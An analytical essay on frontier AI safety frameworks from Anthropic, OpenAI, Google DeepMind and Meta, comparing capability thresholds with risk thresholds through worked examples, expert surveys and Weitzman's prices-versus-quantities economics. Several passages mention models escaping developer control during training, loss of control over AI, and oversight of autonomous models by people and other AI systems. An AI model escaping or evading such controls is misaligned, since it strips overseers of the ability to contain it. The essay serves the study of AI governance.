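Of the three companies, only Anthropic gave enough figures to check whether a model's growth between tests would stay within a safety margin. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would fully reassess a model once its effective compute had grown fourfold, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The 2023 policy also used the fourfold threshold, but with three months instead of six.

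In an appendix, Anthropic estimated the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Each year, training compute had grown about 4.2 times, better training methods had been worth another 2.8 times, and improvements after training had been worth roughly 3 times, the last figure being an informal guess. Together that makes

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

At this pace, a model grows by √35 ≈ 5.9 times in six months, which only just fits inside the old sixfold margin. A company scaling faster than average could come just short of both triggers. Its model would then have grown by:

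- With the three-month clock: 4 × 3^(1/4) ≈ 5.3 times, still inside the margin
- With the six-month clock: 4 × 3^(1/2) ≈ 6.9 times, beyond the margin

Anthropic also allowed about a month to finish the tests, and a month of progress at the average pace adds roughly another third. The 2023 schedule therefore left slightly more room than ordinary progress required, but the later schedule would not reliably have left enough, even with the same margin.

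Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024, in the same revision that lengthened the interval between tests. Its staff had found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic also concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It promised informal forecasts of how a model would perform in the next round of tests, and it allowed the official in charge of the policy to limit further training if a model had only just stayed below a threshold. These measures are sensible against gradual growth in capabilities, but they protect against a sudden jump only if someone forecasts it.

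OpenAI ties its tests to deployments rather than a fixed schedule. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier, and any smaller update that proves unexpectedly capable. The public should therefore not receive an untested new model, however large the jump in capability. The policy is weaker before release. OpenAI will test a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage, so an unforeseen jump could go unexamined while training continues.

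Google DeepMind fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they are materially more capable. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, designed to go off early enough that a model will not reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It can test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress speeds up. But it does not publish the gap between the alert thresholds and the critical levels, so outsiders cannot work out how large a jump in capability the alerts would catch.

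### Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

Each of these policies relies on human judgment, not test scores alone. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, made the decision. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI reviewer objected that the company does not say who that is, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

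The rule for doubtful cases may matter more than who decides. Suppose the tests leave a 30% chance that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A company that acts only once it is satisfied that the model has reached the threshold would release it without the extra safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy reversed the burden of proof. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that this might apply for a substantial period in which no model was demonstrably close to the threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such general rule, but OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out.

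This rule matters a lot after a jump in capabilities, because the company's old tests may all be too easy and its new ones unfinished. The company will often not know whether the model has crossed a threshold, and since the burden of proof is on showing safety, that uncertainty is enough to trigger action.

Google DeepMind's policy is more flexible when a model reaches an alert threshold. The company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, which will usually include safeguards. If it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may instead move the alert threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reproduces Google's finding that this model, like Gemini 3 Pro before it, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google continued to apply safeguards. Repeated alerts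 may work as intended by prompting a closer look at each model, but they may also lead people to expect that the closer look will find nothing.

### Which safeguards, and are they ready?

For a model at High, OpenAI lists how severe harm could occur, matches each route to harm with a safeguard, and measures how well the safeguard works. It might guard against criminals by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or restricting it to trusted customers. To guard against the model acting harmfully on its own, OpenAI might limit its permissions or have people and other AI systems oversee its actions. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, so the last part of the process again depends on judgement.

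Companies' if-then commitments have often not specified the safeguards required at the highest capability levels. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework specified no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and promised to halt further development until it had specified them. Anthropic expected its upper weapons threshold to require a standard called ASL-4, whose details it planned to add later. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate the right measures for future models and may determine them when a model reaches the relevant level.

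A company can fill such a gap if capabilities grow slowly, but if they jump, it has to fall back on its default. OpenAI's default was to stop, which is costly but safe as long as the company keeps to it. Google DeepMind's is to work out a response under whatever commercial pressure it faces at the time.

Companies can also narrow a safeguard as they approach the threshold that requires it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect model weights against. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant threats did not call for protection against such insiders. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before it took effect. In 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind included insider-risk teams and identity checks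 among the measures it suggested for its new security standard.

### Training, release and exceptions

The three policies stop different things. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not yet in place, the company had to use quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that was impossible, it promised to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the company's security was good enough. Anthropic dropped this last promise in 2026.

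OpenAI allows training to continue at High if it has suitable security, and requires safeguards against misuse only before release. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards for misuse risks only before external release, so a model at a critical level can stay in training and internal use while the company works on them. For risks from automated research, it also requires these safeguards before high-risk internal use.

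These differences determine whom a policy protects after a jump in capabilities. A rule that applies only at release offers no protection if a model escapes its developer's control during training or a spy steals it from the company's servers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out protections for each stage, starting with isolated environments for models still in research.

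All three policies also let the company weigh competing considerations near the end of the process. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It may also accept a higher residual risk if other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected. In version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, though it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation. A threshold guarantees that the company will examine a model closely, but these exceptions limit how much it constrains what the company does next.

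### Do thresholds create false confidence?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, two researchers at MIRI, think companies rely on capability tests for more than the tests can show. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), they accept that a test can show a model has at least a certain ability, but argue that current methods cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, reliably forecast the next model's abilities, or robustly assess the risk from a model that acts on its own. Their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists the assumptions behind a reassuring result: the company has thought of every important threat, its proxy tasks are good indicators of the real danger, and its testers brought out the model's full ability. They find that companies cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, and they want regulators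 to halt development where a company fails to justify them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, reached a similar verdict in its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025, for which a panel of experts graded seven developers. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale harm. One reviewer found that even these three usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk it was meant to detect, and had very low confidence that they would detect dangerous capabilities in time. The grades reflect the panel's opinion of published material. A company may have better reasons than it publishes, but outsiders can't rely on reasons they haven't seen.

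Defenders of thresholds can reply that a rough threshold set beforehand still constrains a company more than having none. Staff have to prepare safeguards before a launch date is at stake, and employees, journalists and regulators have something specific to ask about. To ignore the threshold, the company must break its word or rewrite the policy in public. OpenAI's conduct offers some support for this argument. When it treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were, it accepted extra work because of a limit it had set earlier. A company that only weighed risks against benefits could have taken the same precautions, but no specific commitment would have required them.

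The reply makes a convincing case for having thresholds, but it does not answer MIRI's complaint about what companies infer from them. Google DeepMind considers the risk of further developing and deploying a model acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's capability levels, because such a model should lack the capabilities needed for serious harm. If the tests miss a capability, this rule lets the company proceed anyway. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, weak tests had the opposite effect, because the company had to add safeguards if it could not show that a model was safe. Taken strictly, MIRI's argument would mean treating every frontier model as over the threshold under that rule, since no test could prove otherwise. Anthropic avoided this by requiring a strong case instead of proof, and it decided for itself when the case was strong enough.

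## Can a limit be set on risk itself?

A company sets a capability threshold because it expects models above that level to cause too much harm. But the threshold only describes what a model can do, not how likely the harm is or how many people it would affect. A risk threshold is also a fixed limit, but it applies directly to risk, which companies estimate under the trade-off approach. Expected harm is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its size. For example, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that an attack kills 1,000 people amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year.

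Regulators in other dangerous industries already use such limits, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, asked whether AI companies could do the same. US aviation rules allow a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The nuclear rule therefore combines the two approaches, since the upper limit applies whatever the benefits and operators weigh costs against benefits only below it.

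### Setting one threshold with another

Koessler and her colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. With a risk threshold, a company can measure cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and notice if it is tolerating far more risk from one than the other. It also has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it knows how its new model scores. Because the limit applies to the harm, the company can change its safeguards as better ones appear.

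A regulator can still take AI's benefits to society into account by setting a looser limit for a more beneficial technology. Maritime regulators did something similar when they used company revenues to work out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenues would reflect what AI contributes to basic science. Even so, weighing benefits when setting the limit is different from weighing them at each launch, when the company has a finished product to sell.

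As with Hand's formula, the probability is hard to estimate because there are few past cases to draw on. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. And a company that wants to launch a model has a reason to keep the estimate low.

Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would choose a limit on risk, model how its AI could lead to the harm, and then work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It would then test its models for that capability, which is easier than estimating the risk each time. The researchers would use the risk estimate to help set the capability threshold but would not rely on it alone, because it may be wrong.

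### A worked example

Suppose a company decides that its model must not add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. The UK's Health and Safety Commission has used the same figure as its upper limit for accidents of that size in transporting dangerous substances. The company thinks its model would mainly help novices with laboratory work, so it estimates the added risk as

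n × c × (q − q₀)

where n is the number of serious attempts a year, c is the chance that a group gets everything else right, and q and q₀ are the chances that it completes the laboratory work with and without the model.

The following estimates are invented. There is one serious attempt a decade (n = 0.1), a group has a 1% chance of getting everything else right (c = 0.01), and 5% of groups could do the laboratory work unaided (q₀ = 0.05). The added risk reaches the limit when

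0.1 × 0.01 × (q − 0.05) = 0.0001

which gives q = 0.15. The company's capability threshold is therefore a model that enables novices to complete the work more than 15% of the time. It can test for this in a laboratory study, using a harmless organism.

The same calculation shows how effective the safeguards must be. If novices succeed 65% of the time with the model's help, the added risk is six times the limit, so the company would have to stop at least five out of six groups from getting that help.

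All of this depends on the estimates. If the company is wrong by a factor of ten about how often people attempt such attacks, the threshold moves a long way:

| Serious attempts | Permitted rise in novices' success rate | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One a century | 100 percentage points | None, since no model could help this much |
| One a decade | 10 percentage points | 15% |
| One a year | 1 percentage point | 6% |

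The company would never need safeguards against this threat if there were one attempt a century, but if there were one a year, it would need them even for a model that helped so little that a study could hardly detect the difference. In a trial with 100 novices in each group, one group would have five successes and the other six, which could easily be chance. A tenfold error in c would have the same effect.

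The choice of limit matters even more. For accidents that kill 1,000 people at fixed installations and in tunnels, Switzerland's environment office treats a yearly probability above one in a billion as unacceptable. This limit is 100,000 times stricter than the British figure. Applied here, it would permit almost no help.

### Estimating the risk of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a better place to start than biological risks because they happen constantly and leave records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

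The team first estimated these factors for a world with little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence and past cases. It then estimated how the factors would change once AI systems reached particular scores on two tests of hacking ability. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and gave estimates again. To produce more estimates, the team asked language models to act as experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

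In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage. It rose significantly further when the team assumed AI that could reliably complete every task in the two tests. No single factor explained the increase, as AI helped attackers try more often and succeed more often.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about the chance of success. Their disagreement also grew as the test tasks got harder, so their estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. The simulated experts often predicted smaller increases than the humans, and with more confidence. That is a reason to distrust them as a cheap substitute for human experts, particularly if a company would prefer a low estimate.

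Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions yet. They published the figures so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, which is harder when one expert calls a risk "moderate" and another "significant". They also point out that a company that measures only capabilities can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how the method samples repeatedly from the experts' estimates to produce a range of possible risks, with a probability for each. A company could compare its limit with the average of that range or with a pessimistic figure near the top. If the experts disagree widely, the average might be below the limit while the pessimistic figure is far above it. A usable risk threshold therefore has to specify how confident the company must be that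 the risk is below the limit.

### What experts think

In autumn 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University surveyed experts about thresholds. They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

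| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| The limitations of model tests make capability thresholds hard to use | 1.21 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
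| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were almost equally worried about measuring risk and measuring capability. This weakens the case for relying mainly on capability thresholds, which assumes that capabilities are much easier to measure. The experts also only mildly supported using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Private-sector participants were neutral on a similar statement (−0.08), while the rest tended to agree (0.70).

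They were more supportive of a system like the nuclear industry's, with one limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty to reduce risk in between unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule against deploying a model that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00). Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the survey may have made thresholds seem more desirable.

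### Acceptable risk under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes some of these ideas. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign up to this chapter commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model.

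CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk and compare the estimate with measurable tiers it has defined beforehand. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that the company must quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in its testing. It must also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office before putting it on the market. But the company writes the criteria itself, so the Code sets no common limit on risk.

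OpenAI's response shows how much room this leaves. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and losing control of a model. Yet its "risk tiers" describe what a model can do. A risk threshold needs both a size of harm and a probability, and OpenAI gives a size for the harms it covers but doesn't say what probability would be too high. It promises to deploy a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing for "appropriate safety margins", but outsiders have no figure to check that promise against.

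### Meta's outcome-based thresholds

Meta, which develops the Llama and Muse models, starts by listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. For each outcome, Meta describes "threat scenarios" that could lead to it and the capabilities a model would need to contribute. In one scenario, an AI system finds and exploits software flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find.

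A model reaches Meta's High threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios. It reaches the Critical threshold if just continuing to develop it could do so, or if releasing it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not prevent this.

Meta argues that outcomes are a better basis for thresholds than capabilities because outcomes change less as technology advances. The argument has some merit, since a model that gains an ability nobody had listed can still reach the threshold if the ability would help someone carry out a scenario. But Meta has to notice the ability first, and it relies on capability tests to do so, as other companies do. In cybersecurity, it starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category counts as High, and Meta holds back the planned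 deployment until it has finished more realistic tests.

Meta's "risk thresholds" include no probabilities. In its example of acceptable safeguards in biology, a model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical techniques to get around its defences. Meta does not convert these percentages into the chance of an attack, so readers can't tell how much risk it is accepting.

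When Meta published version 2 of its framework, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described it as "more rigorous" than the original. That is true of the main standard for deciding which models qualify. The original mainly asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the model was essential to it. Version 2 mainly requires the model to be only a material factor, so more models should qualify. But Meta also softened its response to those models, changing the instruction from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the Critical threshold and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at High.

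### If a competitor has already released a similar model

All of these limits raise the question of what to compare a model with. Koessler and her colleagues generally favour using marginal risk, the risk a model adds, for threats that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. But they note that a company could compare its model with a world without AI, its competitors' current models, or even models it expects competitors to release.

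Some frameworks go further and let a company relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI says that if another developer creates or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done, then meet its own conditions on overall risk, give public notice and remain more protective than the competitor.

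The capability thresholds stay fixed, at least in biology, where OpenAI compares models with the tools of 2021. A competitor's release can change only what OpenAI does once a model has reached a threshold. But other companies' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without a formal adjustment. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", and this judgement is not subject to the same conditions as a formal adjustment.

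The EU's Code has a narrower exemption, under which a company need not follow the commitment on protecting a model from theft if the model is "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. Meta's framework has no explicit clause about competitors, but its baseline is inconsistent. Several of its cyber scenarios compare a model with what would be feasible without frontier AI, while it defines the control group in its human studies as people with "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". As existing models improve, a new one will seem to add less in those studies.

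The case for such clauses is that a safeguard can become a burden with no benefit. In the biology example, the company needed to keep five out of six groups from getting its model's help. If an equally capable, unprotected model is free to download, the groups the company turns away can use that one instead. The safeguards would still inconvenience legitimate biologists and might drive them to the unprotected model too.

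This argument is strongest when the other model's weights are public, because nobody can recall every copy. The EU exemption therefore makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. The argument is much weaker when a competitor runs the model on its own servers, since the competitor could soon fix its safeguards or withdraw the model. OpenAI's clause covers both cases, as well as models that a competitor has developed but not released.

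Marginal limits can lead to risk creep, in which each company's release makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, each slightly more useful to attackers than the last, and each adding 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Each company stays within a marginal limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they add about 1 in 1,000. If risk were measured against a world without AI, the second model would already exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that the problem could be worse if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, because each might then behave recklessly partly on the assumption that the others will.

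Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when the company introduced it. The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the competitor. Two companies that both honour this requirement can't keep undercutting each other, because the less protective one may not go lower. But if a third company has made no such promise, both can still weaken their safeguards almost to its level. The remaining protection is OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk meaningfully. To keep it, OpenAI would have to estimate how many attackers would switch to the competitor's model and how much harm they could do with it, and the cybersecurity experts disagreed most about these kinds of estimates.

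## How would each approach respond to a slow rise and to a sudden jump?

To compare how the two approaches handle slow and fast progress, suppose a company releases a series of models, and a single score measures each model's capability. A model that scores below 10 causes 1 unit of expected harm a month. A model that scores 10 or above causes 100 units a month without safeguards and 10 with them. The safeguards take three months to build.

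Under a threshold policy, the company starts building safeguards when a model reaches 7, and it holds back any model at 10 or above until the safeguards are ready. The level of 7 works like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. Under a reactive trade-off policy, the company releases each model that seems worth its known risks. It starts building safeguards only once it sees harm, and it keeps the model on the market while it builds them.

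### Case A: capability rises slowly

In the slow rise, capability increases by 1 a month. Under the threshold policy, the company starts building safeguards when capability reaches 7 and finishes three months later, when its newest model reaches 10. It releases that model with safeguards, and the harm is 10 units a month.

Under the reactive policy, the company releases the same model without safeguards. The harm is 100 units a month for the three months it takes to build them, or 300 units in all. This total assumes the company notices the harm immediately, and each month it takes to notice adds another 100 units.

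The threshold policy barely works, because capability takes exactly as long to rise from 7 to 10 as the building work takes. If capability rose by 1.5 a month, the rise would take two months and the work would not be finished in time. Infrequent tests would also reduce the time available for building, and real test schedules leave little to spare. A company that tested every second month could find its model just below 7 at one test and almost at 9 by the next.

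### Case B: capability jumps

Suppose capability jumps from 6 to 12 between one model and the next. No model has ever reached 7, so the company with the threshold policy has not started on its safeguards, and its margin does not help. Only its promise to hold the new model back protects the public. The old model stays on the market for three months and causes 3 units of harm in total. Without that promise, the threshold policy would lead to the same 300 units of harm as the reactive policy.

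Holding the model back also means going without its extra benefits. If these would be v units a month, a three-month hold loses 3v units of benefit and avoids 297 units of harm, so it is worthwhile if v is below 99. In that case, a company that weighed risks against benefits would also hold the model back if it knew how harmful the model would be. But it has no experience with a model at 12, and under the reactive policy it learns how harmful the model is from the harm the model causes. The threshold policy doesn't require an estimate of the harm, but the company still needs a test good enough to show that the model has passed 10.

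A hold on release also does nothing about harm that begins during training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised a promise to halt development only after a model has passed the critical threshold, because a dangerous model may already exist by then without adequate protection. The review called for a credible plan to pause before that point.

### Case C: the danger is not on the list

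In this case, the new model's danger comes from an ability that nobody thought to list. The model scores 6 on the company's tests but causes as much harm as a model that scores 12. Because it doesn't trigger the threshold, the company releases it, and it causes 100 units of harm a month. The reactive policy leads to 300 units of harm, as before. The threshold policy could do worse, because it doesn't require the company to start building safeguards when harm appears. If the company spends two months revising its list first, the total rises to 500.

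Real policies have gaps like this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's policy set no threshold for cyberattacks in version 2.2 and dropped them as a category in version 3.0, from February 2026.

A company can still respond to a danger that its policy doesn't cover, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but it then has to weigh the risks case by case.

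### Case D: the company prepares for a jump

A company that weighs risks against benefits does not have to wait for harm. Suppose it can build the safeguards now, before any model is dangerous, at a cost of 15 units. If capability then jumps as in Case B, the new model will cause 10 units of harm a month instead of 100 during the three months that the company would otherwise have spent building. That saves 270 units. If p is the probability of a jump, building early is worthwhile when

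p × 270 > 15

which means when p is above about 5.6%.

The company can therefore have good reason to prepare for a jump even if it doesn't expect one. If it puts the chance at 10%, the safeguards are worth building, though it will probably never need them. As with the decision to delay a release, a small change in the estimate can reverse the answer. A forecaster who says 4% would advise waiting, while one who says 7% would advise building. Higher stakes make the decision easier because a smaller chance justifies building. If ready safeguards saved 2,700 units, a chance of 0.56% would be enough.

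A promise to hold dangerous models back changes the reason for preparing. Suppose the new model would bring benefits of 50 units a month. A company that would hold it back anyway can use ready safeguards to release it three months sooner. It gains 50 units a month in benefits, minus the 9 units by which harm from the safeguarded model exceeds harm from the old one. Over three months, that comes to

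3 × (50 − 9) = 123 units

so building early is worthwhile if the chance of a jump is above 15/123, or about 12%. The company now prepares to avoid a delay, which gives it a commercial reason to do the work. Anthropic had hoped for this effect when it made safeguards a condition of launch.

The table shows the expected harm, in units, during the three months after a dangerous model first becomes available to the company.

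| | Threshold policy | Threshold policy without the hold | Reactive trade-off policy | Trade-off policy with safeguards built early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow rise | 30 | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| B: sudden jump | 3 | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| C: unlisted danger | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300, or 30 if the safeguards happen to cover it |

The results depend on whether the company has a margin, a hold or a good forecast, and either approach can include any of these. A company that weighs risks against benefits could start building safeguards well before it expects to need them. It could also promise not to release a model until it has shown that the harm will be low. A company with a threshold policy could start its safeguards whenever a jump seems likely enough, instead of waiting for a model to reach 7. Either company would then be mixing the two approaches, as most real frameworks do.

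### When does a fixed limit beat a price?

Economists have long studied a similar choice in pollution policy. A government can order a factory to cut its emissions by a fixed amount, or it can charge the factory for each tonne it emits and let it decide how much to cut. The order resembles a threshold, while the charge resembles the trade-off approach because the factory keeps weighing costs against benefits.

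If the government knew every cost and benefit, it could get the same result either way. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which method does better when the government is unsure. Let q be the amount of clean-up, B(q) its benefit and C(q) its cost. The advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is approximately

Δ ≈ σ²/(2C″) + σ²B″/(2C″²)

Here σ² measures the government's uncertainty about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of clean-up. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the factory cleans up more. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit of clean-up helps less than the one before.

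The term σ²/(2C″) is the saving from letting the factory clean up less when clean-up turns out to be expensive and more when it turns out to be cheap. The term containing B″ is the loss to society from uncertainty about the amount of clean-up. A fixed quantity is better when this loss exceeds the saving, which happens when marginal benefit is steeper than marginal cost.

For example, let σ² = 4 and C″ = 1. If the benefit curve is nearly straight, with B″ = −0.25, then Δ = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the price is better. If the curve bends sharply, with B″ = −4, then Δ = 2 − 8 = −6, and the fixed quantity is better.

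One of Weitzman's examples of a sharp bend is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Another is a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering to pay airlines per flight would be the efficient way to hire planes, but too few might come, so ordering the flights is safer.

In the invented example, harm jumps from 1 to 100 at a capability of 10, so Weitzman's reasoning favours a fixed limit there. It favours continuous weighing where harm grows smoothly, as the harm from a translation tool's errors might.

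He also explained that the choice of method matters because everyone has to follow an order until someone revises it, which causes losses. If planners could adjust their orders continually and producers could respond instantly, it would make no difference which method they used. Similarly, the reactive policy in the example does badly because safeguards take three months to build. If they took a day, the reactive policy would cause little more harm than the threshold policy.

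### Does the result apply to AI companies?

Weitzman's formula assumes that the government is only slightly uncertain about marginal cost, so it is much less reliable for a jump from 6 to 12. It also assumes that the shape of the benefit curve is known, but nobody knows at what capability an AI model becomes dangerous. If harm might rise sharply at any point between 8 and 12, the curve averaged over those possibilities rises more gradually, and the case for a fixed limit is weaker.

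That changes if the government plans for the worst case instead of the average. Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, studied a regulator who knows the average harm or benefit from a product but not which users are responsible for most of it. The regulator can choose any price schedule, however complicated, and wants the best worst-case result. The best policy is then a simple limit on quantity, with a ceiling for harmful products and a floor for beneficial ones.

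Kang illustrates this with vaccination. A payment might attract mainly people who are already careful, and so do little to stop the disease, while a mandate would also reach everyone else. But if the regulator knows that the people most eager to get vaccinated are also the most likely to spread the disease, a uniform payment is better. Kang finds that planning for the worst case also favours a fixed quantity under the kind of uncertainty Weitzman studied. For AI, this supports a fixed limit when a company knows too little to tell which uses of a model are dangerous.

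A larger difference is that Weitzman's government is separate from the factory and sets a price the factory has to pay. Under the trade-off approach, an AI company decides for itself how much weight to give the harm it might cause other people, and no one charges it for that harm. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), Weitzman later considered several governments whose pollution affects one another and found that each does best by applying the original rule to its own costs and benefits. If AI companies behaved the same way, a company that would bear only a small part of a catastrophe would have a flatter benefit curve than society does. It would then prefer flexible weighing in some cases where society would be better off with a limit.

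Weitzman also noted that a price is at a disadvantage when output is hard to measure continuously but easy to check against a given level. His example was an open-pit mine, where nobody can record how much pollution seeps into the ground but an inspector can easily see whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Capability thresholds are attractive for a similar reason, though AI tests are much less reliable than an inspection of a mine's equipment.

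*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to AI. In its model, a two-stage rule achieves the best outcome. The regulator first decides whether a system can be released immediately or must go through a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. A tax on the harm does not achieve this outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes. The two-stage rule combines a hold with weighing, since a system in the trial stays out of general use until there is better evidence to weigh.

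A price can also be combined with upper and lower limits on quantity. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, pointed out that this can work better than either a price or a fixed quantity alone, since both are special cases of the combination. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes a similar combination for AI research, with a hard cap on computing power for dangers that could arrive suddenly and a rising tax below the cap for harms that grow smoothly. The blogger adds that a tax becomes less effective at slowing research over time, because companies will pay more as AI becomes more valuable. The trade-off approach has the same weakness, since a more useful model can justify more risk.

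### Do people cooperate to avoid a disaster?

So far the example has involved one company, but several companies may have to show restraint to prevent a disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how well groups prevent a disaster when they know the level that triggers it and when they don't.

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany took part in the experiment, in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend €11 of it on chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15. Students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to give. The instructions did not mention climate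 change.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel determined it at the end. Half of the groups of each kind also faced a loss of uncertain size, between €10 and €20.

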